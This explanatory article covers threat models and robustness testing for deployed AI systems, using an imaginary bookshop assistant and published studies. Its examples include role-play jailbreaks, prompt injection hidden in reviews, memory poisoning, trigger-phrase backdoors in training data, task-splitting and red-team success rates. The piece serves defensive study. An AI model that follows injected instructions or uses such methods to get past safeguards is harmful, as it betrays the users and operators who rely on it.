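# Measuring the robustness of a deployed AI system across its whole threat model

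## How deployed AI systems are attacked and tested

A deployed AI system is an AI model and the software through which people use it. Its operator permits some uses and forbids others, and some people with access to the system will attempt the forbidden ones. Security researchers call these people attackers or adversaries, whether they are criminals, bored customers or testers employed to do it. A system is robust to the extent that it withstands attackers. Measuring robustness begins with a threat model, a statement of which attackers the system must withstand and what counts as a successful attack.

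### The parts of a system and who can reach them

Most current systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, that a security assessment has to cover weaknesses in the whole system, which also includes the user interface, the databases and the modules that process inputs and outputs.

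An imaginary bookshop has an online assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up orders, reads reviews on the web and keeps notes on what people like. The owner's one firm rule is that the assistant must never give away the ending of a novel.

| Part | What it does | How an attacker reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text, using numbers (weights) that training has set | By typing to it, planting documents in its training data, or copying the weights |
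| System prompt | Gives the operator's standing instructions ahead of each conversation | By typing text that overrides the instructions or draws them out |
| Filters | Check requests and answers; often AI models themselves | By wording a request so that the filter lets it through |
| Tools | Search the web, look up orders, send email | By writing something that a tool will bring back, or by supplying a dishonest tool |
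| Stored data | Holds the catalogue and notes from earlier conversations | By changing a source that the system copies from, or by chatting until it saves a false note |
| User accounts | Tie requests to a person whom the operator can limit or ban | By opening a new account or taking over someone else's |

The rows overlap. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The owner's rule, the customer's question and a stranger's book review all reach the model as text, so a sentence in the review can work as an instruction. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps), concludes that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

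Memory makes attacks worse because a planted instruction can persist instead of affecting only one session, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The attacker in the threat model of *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) is a regular user with no extra privileges, who can only send messages. The false records this user plants later distort the answers that other users get. If the bookshop's assistant keeps one shared set of notes, a single customer could plant a false record that every customer wants cookbooks.

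Operators put safeguards (measures that stop misuse or attack) at several of these points at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of the GPT-6 Astra model, describes training the model to refuse, running classifiers (programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden) around it, looking for abuse afterwards, and applying stricter limits to accounts that seem risky. Anthropic's July 2026 post on its Claude Fable 5 model lists much the same layers. An attacker who persuades the model to answer may therefore still get nothing, because a classifier blocks the answer before it reaches them. For the same reason, a test of the model alone measures something different from a test of the whole system.

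### Five kinds of attack

Of the attacks on AI systems, researchers have studied altered inputs the longest. For example, changing the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small to see can make an image classifier label it guacamole. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such changes can often reduce a classifier's accuracy from better than human to the level of random guessing.

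A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. For example, a customer might get the bookshop's assistant to reveal the murderer's name by asking it to play a retired detective reminiscing about the case. Some jailbreaks produce only a single answer, but a universal jailbreak can be reused and works on most of the harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for "most".

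In prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in content that the system reads, such as an email or a web page. For example, a reviewer on a bookshop's website might add a line in pale type telling any AI assistant to recommend a picture book about ducks. The shop's assistant could then recommend that book to a customer who asked for a thriller. The attacker doesn't need to use the assistant or have an account with the shop.

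Attackers can poison a model's training data, compromising the system before it is built. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a small number of documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The models wrote normally until the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Ordinary tests would probably miss the flaw because testers would not know the phrase.

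Most of the table above no longer applies once an attacker has stolen the model's weights. Someone who copies the bookshop's model can run it on their own computer, without filters or an account to ban, and can train it further until it tells endings freely. NIST classes this ability as "model control" and notes that attackers also have it when a developer releases the weights openly or lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). Preventing theft is a matter for conventional security as much as for AI research. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) among the restrictions on Astra.

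### How testers score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ attacks tried

If 10 of 200 attempts get the assistant to reveal an ending, the attack success rate (ASR) is 5%. Some studies count attacker goals instead of attempts, and the rules of the test strongly affect the result. In June 2026, SC Media reported an ASR of 5.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. In that test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get help with a hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. Anthropic said the tasks were mostly simple and unlike real cyber work, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two models than for predicting what a criminal would achieve.

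The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Judging was easy in a second experiment by Souly and colleagues, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The ASR was the share of triggered outputs that switched. Harmful advice is harder to judge. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic disputed this, saying that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

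Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The red team may consist of staff, outside experts, members of the public competing for prize money, or other AI models. Red teams also differ in how much they know about the target. In a white-box test, they have full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights. In a black-box test, they can only send inputs and see the outputs, as a customer would. Gray-box tests fall in between. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they require nothing beyond normal use, and says the main reason for white-box testing is to test against the worst case. Black-box testing alone shows a company little about what someone who stole the weights could do.

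### The trouble with a published list

Suppose the bookshop's owner tries all 200 jailbreaks on a published list. None of them works, so the owner reports an ASR of 0%. The next day a customer takes jailbreak 57, changes its retired detective to a gossiping neighbour, and gets the assistant to reveal the culprit.

The owner's arithmetic was right, but the 200 prompts were a small part of the attack set, which is everything the threat model permits an attacker to try. They were also less informative than most attacks, because the assistant's developer could have read the same list and trained against it. A score of zero would have been decent evidence of robustness if the prompts had been drawn at random from all the attacks customers would ever send, but attackers choose their prompts by keeping what works and rewording what fails.

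A January 2025 post on the *Technical Blog* of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes a test of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI staff ran the agent on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and measuring their success on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model and these rates are now old, but the agent was the same in both tests, so the gap came entirely from the choice of attacks. Attacks designed or adjusted against a particular defence are called adaptive attacks.

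### From small changes to images to anything at all

The field is older than language models. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace it back to work on spam filters in the mid-2000s, which showed that slight edits could carry a message past the filter. It grew quickly after 2014, when researchers found that tiny changes to images fooled the best neural networks of the day, and much of the work that followed used a tidy version of the problem. Given an image x, the attacker may submit any image x′ in which no pixel value has moved by more than a small amount ε:

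|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, with ε = 8/255 a common choice

The attacker can change each pixel's brightness by up to eight of 255 steps, or 8/255 on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). These changes are too small to alter what the picture shows, so the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat". The attack set is the box of all images within this limit around the original, and the attacker wins if the model mislabels any of them. A computer can search for such an image by following the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes raise the model's error fastest.

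Language models have no such box. The bookshop's assistant must never reveal an ending, whatever the customer types, so there is no original input from which to measure a distance. The attacker can use role-play, very long messages, strings of nonsense, and conversations that approach the ending gradually over many turns. For an agent, the attack set also includes anything a stranger might write on a page the agent reads. Some threat models let the attacker retrain the model, which would have made no sense in the image problem because the attacker could simply have trained the classifier to be wrong.

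In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic about this change, because a decade of work did not solve the earlier, better-defined problem and the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They are harder to define partly because the box is missing and partly because "harmful" has no formal meaning. Even a harmful output does not always show a weakness, since a user who pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it has learned nothing new.

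The problem is harder to solve for language models than for image models because attackers and defenders have both lost their best tools. Text is made of discrete words, so gradients help attackers much less than they do with pixels. A program also can't directly maximise "produce something harmful", so automated attacks often aim for a proxy, such as making the model begin its reply with "Sure". Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still find worse failures than automated search does. That may be changing, as OpenAI says that intensive automated red teaming found universal jailbreaks, which it used to strengthen the safeguards of GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor. Defenders of image models could sometimes prove that no image in a defined set would fool the model, but nobody can offer such a proof for language models because nobody can specify the full set of attacks.

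The judge that evaluates a model's answers is usually another language model, and Rando and colleagues find several faults with this. Many judges count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is useless. In OpenAI's headline result, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures correspond to attack success rates of 8.5% and 41% only if every answer that was not a refusal was useful to the attacker. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model. A defence may also resemble the judge too closely. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, the earlier workshop version of the paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues imagine a system that guarantees itself a perfect score by running the judge internally and blocking whatever the judge flags.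 Companies also update their models without notice, so outsiders can't be sure whether two tests examined the same system.

One reasonable objection is that researchers have finally moved from a toy problem to the real one, which was bound to look messier. Another is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not find the right label. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, which makes it very hard to check that the model has avoided those outputs.

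The best-supported objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The Astra and Fable figures both support this, and Rando and colleagues largely agree, even though they state in their paper's full title that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress". They claim that the average case has improved while the worst case has barely changed. The results of a public contest, reported in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, fit that claim fairly well. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The success rate of these attacks differed sharply between models, but every model was hijacked at least once.

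Rando and colleagues want scientists to return to small, formal sub-problems on which progress is measurable. That seems sensible for science, but it doesn't help the operator of a live system much, because customers and thieves won't limit their behavior to those sub-problems.

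## What a threat model specifies

The bookshop's owner can't list every attack in advance, but can state which attackers the assistant has to withstand. Suppose the owner also makes the assistant a customer-service agent. It reads the shop's email, looks up orders, opens parcel-tracking pages and issues refunds of up to $50 without asking anyone, so an attacker can now take money as well as spoil a novel. The shop allows refunds only within 30 days of purchase, and only if the customer returns the book.

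A threat model for this agent has six components.

| Component | What it settles | The owner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What the attacker wants | A refund that the policy forbids, another customer's details, a stalled inbox, or text that the agent should refuse to write |
| Access | Which parts of the system the attacker can touch | Emails to the shop, web pages that the agent opens, and old emails that the shop uses for training |
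| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the system | The refund policy, which is on the website, but not the system prompt or the weights |
| Resources | How much time, money, computing power and help the attacker has | Up to a month, $1,000 and 50 email accounts |
| Rules | What the attacker may not do | Lying is allowed, but bribing staff and breaking into the shop's bank are not |
| Success criterion | What counts as a successful attack | Money leaves the shop against the policy, private details get out, customers wait more than a day for a reply, or the agent writes the text |

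The row on rules records which attacks the owner has left to others, such as the bank and the police. Thieves won't obey the rules, but the record keeps people from later assuming that a good test result covers those attacks.

### How the list of components grew

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks along three axes, using the example of a program that learns to tell hostile network traffic from normal traffic. The first axis, influence, separates attackers who alter the training from those who only probe the finished program. The second, specificity, runs from getting one chosen intrusion past the program to getting any intrusion past it. The third, security violation, separates a loss of integrity, where hostile traffic passes as normal, from a loss of availability, where the program makes so many errors that nobody can use it. Combining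 the axes helps identify attacks that are easy to overlook, such as corrupting the training until the program rejects so much legitimate traffic that the administrator switches it off.

Those axes left out what the attacker knows. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) models an attacker who pursues a goal rationally, given some knowledge of the system and some power to change its data. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, use the same scheme and write the attacker's knowledge as a list:

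θ = (training data, features, learning algorithm, trained weights)

Features are the properties of an input that the model uses. A typical gray-box attacker knows two of the four items, the features and the algorithm, and estimates the rest by training a substitute model on similar data. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something, since anyone attacking an animal classifier can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals.

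Once these things are settled, finding the best attack becomes an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation:

best attack = the a in Φ that maximises A(a, θ)

Φ is the set of inputs the attacker can produce, and A(a, θ) is how well attack a serves the attacker's goal, given knowledge θ. Access and rules determine Φ, and goals determine A. The formula has no symbol for resources because it describes an attacker who finds the best attack however long the search takes.

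Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether researchers had chosen a realistic Φ. More than fifty papers on defending image classifiers had used the box of small pixel changes described earlier. Gilmer and colleagues set out five possible constraints on the attacker's input, from the tightest to the loosest:

- **A change nobody can see.** They looked for a real product whose attackers would need this and found no compelling case.
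- **Any change that preserves the content.** Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture crudely, as long as viewers can still follow the fight.
- **Any input that looks normal.** A banned visitor can wear any disguise that the guards would take for a real face.
- **Any input with the right payload.** A spammer can write anything that still delivers the advertisement.
- **Any input at all.** A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by its face recognition has nobody to keep up appearances for.

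They also asked who moves first, because a defender who has already seen the attack has a large advantage. In their best-known example, an attacker knocks over a stop sign. This is easier than the attack many papers imagined, which is to alter the sign subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it. It also works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. The refund agent has a similar weakness if the shop also gives refunds by telephone, because a customer can get the money by lying to the person who answers, without using the AI.

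The current NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, gives attackers of generative AI four goals. Three are the familiar breaches of availability, integrity and privacy. The fourth, misuse enablement, means getting round the restrictions on what a system will produce, and it is where jailbreaks belong. NIST also lists four capabilities:

- query access, or sending inputs to the system
- resource control, or changing documents and pages that the model will read
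- training data control
- model control

NIST classifies attacks by type of system, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. Its term "resource control" doesn't refer to the attacker's budget, so whoever writes the threat model has to add time and money. NIST leaves ordinary hacking to conventional security taxonomies, but the shop's owner can't ignore it, because someone who steals a customer's email password can write to the agent as that customer.

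The answers also change with the deployment. Moia and colleagues tie threats to design choices, such as where a system's prompts come from, what it can access and whether it keeps learning. The bookshop's old threat model went out of date when the owner connected the inbox, even if nobody had changed the AI model.

### Deciding what counts as success

Tests of rule-enforcing agents show how much the success criterion matters. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on agents that enforced the policies of an airline and a shop. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the specific forbidden action the attacker wanted, such as cancelling a ticket that the policy made final. If the agent tried to cancel the ticket but called the wrong tool, the attack counted as a failure even though the agent had done its job badly.

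Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, used a stricter standard for agents in a simulated bank. An agent passed a fraud scenario only if it met every requirement for that scenario. Typically it had to leak no protected data, recognise the warning sign, give the right reason if it handed the case to a person, and log any action that mattered. In a preliminary trial that ran each of 107 scenarios once, four agents scored between 49% and 65%. An agent could block a fraud and still fail for giving the wrong reason, a case that Nakash and colleagues would have counted as a failed attack.

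The bookshop's owner must also decide what counts as a successful attack. An attacker might get the agent to promise a refund by email, but the agent might never send the money. Under the criterion in the table above, that attack has failed, though a customer with the email may argue that the shop owes them the refund.

### The threat model as a triple

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a threat model for jailbreaking in three parts:

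M = (s, 𝒟, C)

- **s is the success criterion.** s(R; P) equals 1 if response R to request P is a behavior that the operator wants to prevent, and 0 if it isn't.
- **𝒟 is a distribution over goals.** It gives the harmful requests that attackers make and how often they make each one.
- **C stands for the conditions on the attacker.** It takes in access, knowledge, resources and rules.

The criterion s is an ideal that testers generally can't apply directly, so they use a judge as an imperfect substitute. A criterion can be precise and still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting an attack as successful whenever the response contains the word "hibiscus".

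The main addition to the older schemes is 𝒟. Suppose that, under the owner's conditions, 2% of attempts to get a forbidden refund succeed, and so do 20% of attempts to get another customer's details. The overall attack success rate depends on what the attackers want:

- If 90% want refunds and 10% want details, it is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.
- If 10% want refunds and 90% want details, it is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%.

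The agent is the same in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues build on this point to argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound.

Nobody knows 𝒟 before launch. The owner could base a starting guess on past fraud, but attackers who learn that customer details are easier to get than refunds will start asking for details. Chouldechova and colleagues apply the definition only to attacks made by prompting, and say that attacks through the weights or fine-tuning need a different set-up. For the refund agent, R has to include the agent's actions as well as its words.

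### What a jailbreak test reaches

The next table combines the owner's four goals with three kinds of access and two levels of resources. "Small" resources are one evening and one email account, and "large" resources are a month, $1,000 and 50 accounts. Each entry shows whether a standard jailbreak test would cover that combination. Such a test sends the agent a fixed list of published prompts, each asking for text that the agent should refuse to write, and a judge reads the replies.

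| Access | Resources | Forbidden refund | Customer's details | Stalled inbox | Forbidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to the shop | Small | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| Emails to the shop | Large | No | No | No | **Partly** |
| Web pages the agent opens | Small | No | No | No | No |
| Web pages the agent opens | Large | No | No | No | No |
| Emails used for training | Small | No | No | No | No |
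| Emails used for training | Large | No | No | No | No |

The test covers one cell of 24 and part of another. The second cell is marked "partly" because some published prompts took their inventors weeks of work, but none was written against this agent. The count doesn't measure danger, since some cells matter far more than others. One evening's emails, for example, probably won't affect the training much. The owner may drop that row, but should do so deliberately and record the decision.

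A jailbreak test might still be useful if its result predicted what would happen in the refund column. The airline experiment by Nakash and colleagues suggests that it doesn't. They ran 20 scenarios four times each against an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with several kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Stock jailbreak prompt | 35% |
| Simulated customer who asks for the forbidden thing without any strategy | 42.5% |
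| Emotional pressure | 50% |
| Attacker that studies the airline's policy and plans around it | 70% |

The stock jailbreak succeeded less often than simply asking, but the gap was only six runs out of 80 and could be chance. The policy-aware attacker's lead over both is too large to be chance. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. A prompt designed to extract forbidden text is probably still a poor test of whether an agent will break a refund policy.

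The attacker's goal affected the success rate even more than its method did. In the shop version, the agent had to verify a customer's identity before doing anything sensitive, and the attacker tried to make it skip that step. The policy-aware attacker succeeded only 6.7% of the time against GPT-4o, but 46.7% of the time against a Qwen model.

### Attack lists, risk estimates and usage policies

People often use other documents, such as a list of known attacks, in place of a threat model. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) catalogues more than 30 jailbreak methods and the access each one needs. Such a catalogue is useful for choosing tests, but it covers only methods that already exist. A threat model describes attackers, so it also covers new methods that someone with the stated access and resources could invent.

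A risk estimate adds to a threat model how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a tool that produces one. The system's owner picks a type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, then answers questions about how feasible various attacks are and how much harm they would do. The tool combines the answers with success rates from published studies and ranks the attacks. The first step, choosing the attacker, is the part that belongs to a threat model. The distribution 𝒟 includes only one kind of likelihood, the share of attackers who want each thing. It doesn't include the number of attackers, so the shop can't use it to calculate how much money it should expect to lose.

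A usage policy states what users may not do. It can inform a success criterion, but deriving one from it takes care. Chu and colleagues tested prompts written to break OpenAI's rule on political activities. They reported success rates above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for the category. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rule, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be fine.

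### How far published threat models differ

Researchers report attack success rates for very different attackers. In Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, the attacker may send only one text message, and cannot tailor it to the model under attack or change the model's settings. Xu, Hu and colleagues allow far more. Their black-box attacker can keep rewriting a prompt in response to refusals, and their white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients. But they rule out fine-tuning, access to the training data and pre-filling (writing the start of the model's answer for it). Their attacker with "full access" is therefore weaker than someone who steals the weights and retrains the model.

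Some of these threat models contain others. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a more powerful attacker can always copy a weaker one, so an attack that works under a narrow threat model also works under any wider one with the same goals and success criterion. But robustness under a narrow threat model doesn't imply robustness under a wider one. Bisconti and colleagues hid harmful requests in short stories, each sent as a single message, and succeeded 71.3% of the time on average across 26 models, most of them from 2025. That is strong evidence of weakness because the attacker could do so little. A result of 0% would not have shown whether the models could resist an attacker who can send a second message.

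### Accidents, split tasks and second systems

A customer might mistype an order number and receive a refund for someone else's book. The refund violates the shop's policy, but the customer wasn't trying to do anything wrong. NIST excludes failures of this kind from its taxonomy, and the customer doesn't meet the usual definition of an attacker. The owner should still fix the fault, because an agent can't detect a customer's intentions and a dishonest customer who hears about the mistake can repeat it deliberately. That would be an attack within the threat model, even though the original accident is outside it.

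The definition is harder to apply when an attacker splits up a task. Suppose a customer wants a forbidden $500 refund and asks for it in ten parts of $50. Each part is within the agent's limit and may look reasonable by itself, so a criterion that examines one response at a time could return 0 ten times. Applying s to the whole conversation, as Pai and Xian do, catches this when the requests share a conversation. In their simulated bank, a transfer between a customer's own accounts is normally fine, but it becomes forbidden once the caller has admitted that the money belongs to other people. If an attacker uses 50 email accounts to spread the requests over 50 conversations, the criterion has to cover everything that attacker does. A tester can arrange that because the tester knows which accounts belong to the same attacker, but the shop usually doesn't know this.

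An attacker may also use a second AI system. If that system only helps prepare the attack, the conditions C can cover it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target itself, from transfer attacks, developed on another model and then tried on the target. The case is harder when each system supplies part of the harm. The bookshop's agent might confirm a customer's street, and a florist's agent the house number. If each shop's policy allows its own disclosure, s is 0 for both systems, yet the attacker has the address. A criterion that covered both systems would catch this, but neither shop could run the test alone. The bookshop's owner could instead count disclosing any part of an address as a successful attack, but the agent would then fail for some harmless disclosures.

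## Which attackers belong in the threat model

The bookshop's owner allowed for an attacker with up to a month, $1,000 and 50 email accounts. The owner could also have included someone with a year and a million dollars, who could probably do more harm. The usual way to set the limit is to sort attackers into levels and choose the highest level the system must withstand.

### Six attributes of an attacker

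Labels such as "sophisticated" combine abilities that vary separately. A lone microbiologist, for example, may know a lot about viruses but very little about AI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) instead rates attackers on six attributes. The taxonomy covers people who might use an AI model to mount cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

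| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Types prompts into existing apps | Runs a model independently | Builds software around models | Changes a model's weights | Makes breakthroughs |
| Domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Has some expertise and can plan | Works and troubleshoots alone | Has intuitive mastery |
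| Organisation (C) | One person or a tiny cluster | About 4–12 people with an informal leader | 12–30 people with set roles | 30–100 people under central command | 100 or more, with lasting institutional knowledge |
| Infrastructure (I) | What anyone can get | Restricted resources, such as a university laboratory | Purpose-built resources that the attacker controls | Large permanent facilities | (no fifth tier) |
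| Money (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Zhang based the boundaries of the money and time tiers on records of real attacks. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million making sarin. The time tiers are less certain. They combine how long terrorists planned with how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed, and Zhang treats both only as rough guides.

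A complete profile takes one tier from each row, which allows 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 combinations. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher:

[S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]

One example attacker has graduate training in microbiology, works alone, can use a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and has pursued the plan for months. Zhang suggests that a test for this attacker should measure how much a model helps with planning, since the researcher already knows the textbook material. The other example, a five-person criminal gang [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2], has more money and more skill with AI but knows less about its targets. A test for the gang should measure whether the model supplies that missing knowledge. Calling both attackers "moderately capable" would hide this difference in what the tests should measure.

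The tiers are harder to apply than they look in the table. Zhang rates the researcher S2 but describes them as having little experience of AI beyond consumer apps, which fits S1 better. The gang is rated I3, the tier for attackers who own their infrastructure, but it rents its own. These may be slips, but they suggest that two people could easily give the same attacker different profiles, and Zhang doesn't report testing whether they would agree.

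The taxonomy also has no attribute for access to the system or knowledge of how it works. That makes sense for Zhang's main concern, models whose weights anyone can download, because everyone has the same complete access to them. The bookshop's owner would have to add both attributes, because a former employee who has read the system prompt is more dangerous than a stranger with the same skills and money.

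### How developers describe their attackers

Zhang also read the safety policies that 12 AI developers had published by April 2026 and extracted every description of an attacker. Four developers (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) described no attackers for either weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic described attackers who might build weapons but none who might mount cyberattacks. Magic, which builds coding models, gave the most specific description, of someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other developers used labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them.

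Several of these developers also promise realistic tests, but a vague description of the attacker makes that promise hard to check. Zhang asks, for example, whether a tester should give the attacker five tries at a task or a hundred. The term "well-resourced" doesn't specify a number, and the number could easily determine whether the model passes. Developers may have more precise profiles in private, but outsiders need those profiles to compare two companies' results. Zhang found the least detail from open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

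### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

An older method from conventional security rates an attacker with a single number. Evaluators using the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, add points for five factors to calculate the "attack potential" that an attack requires.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 for less than a week | 19 for more than six months |
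| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for several kinds of expert |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 for public information | 11 for the most closely guarded secrets |
| Access | 0 for unlimited | 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard | 9 for several custom-built tools |

A comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, shows that time carries the most weight. A total score of 0 to 9 is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and anything above 24 Beyond High.

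Suppose a customer spends three weeks devising an email that gets the bookshop's agent to pay a forbidden refund:

- **Time:** 4 points, for more than two weeks but no more than a month.
- **Expertise:** 3 points, if the evaluator considers the customer proficient.
- **Knowledge:** 0 points, because the refund policy is on the website.
- **Access:** 0 points, because anyone can email the shop at any hour.
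- **Equipment:** 0 points, for a laptop.

The total is 7, so the attack is Basic. If the evaluator calls the same customer an expert, the expertise score rises to 6, the total rises to 10, and the attack becomes Enhanced-Basic. That judgement would decide whether an agent that only has to resist Basic attackers passes. An attacker who has an AI model write and try the emails might need only a weekend, which would cut the time score to 1. Common Criteria describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for a particular technology.

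The level also limits the testing. An evaluator checking resistance to Moderate attackers isn't expected to look for weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could use, but has to report any that turn up. FMV, the Swedish certification authority, asks for reports of weaknesses only one level above the target, because evaluators will rarely recognise harder ones. A certificate of this kind states the highest attacker level it covers, which the term "well-resourced" does not, but it gives almost no information about stronger attackers.

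### What is known about real attackers

An operator might prefer to set the level by finding out who actually attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which the attacker had used gradients, which researchers favour. They then examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

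Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. The phishing pages are weaker evidence than they look, because the company set aside only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A good gradient attack would produce a page that the detector confidently classified as benign, so the company would not have set it aside.

Other researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies network intrusion detectors, uses the lack of real cases to argue that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients but says they could run much the same search by trial and error. This second argument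 seems right only if trial and error takes little effort, which depends on how many tries the system allows.

For language models, the best evidence comes from developers' reports of misuse. The cases that Anthropic (2025) published in August include a romance-scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each attacker a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

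Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The one attacker whom Guru and colleagues single out for a maximum score of 100 used 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. This attacker stood out for using software that let Claude carry out most of an espionage campaign by itself. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because the sample includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and an unskilled person who achieved nothing would seldom leave that much detail.

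Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several attackers who would be hard to place on any scale. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month, using only stolen API keys (the credentials software uses to connect to a model). Zhang's money attribute would miss this person's real resources, because the keys' owners paid for the computing. A group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it. It also says these cases "aren't typical misuse", so they are evidence of what a few people can do with a model, not of what most attackers attempt.

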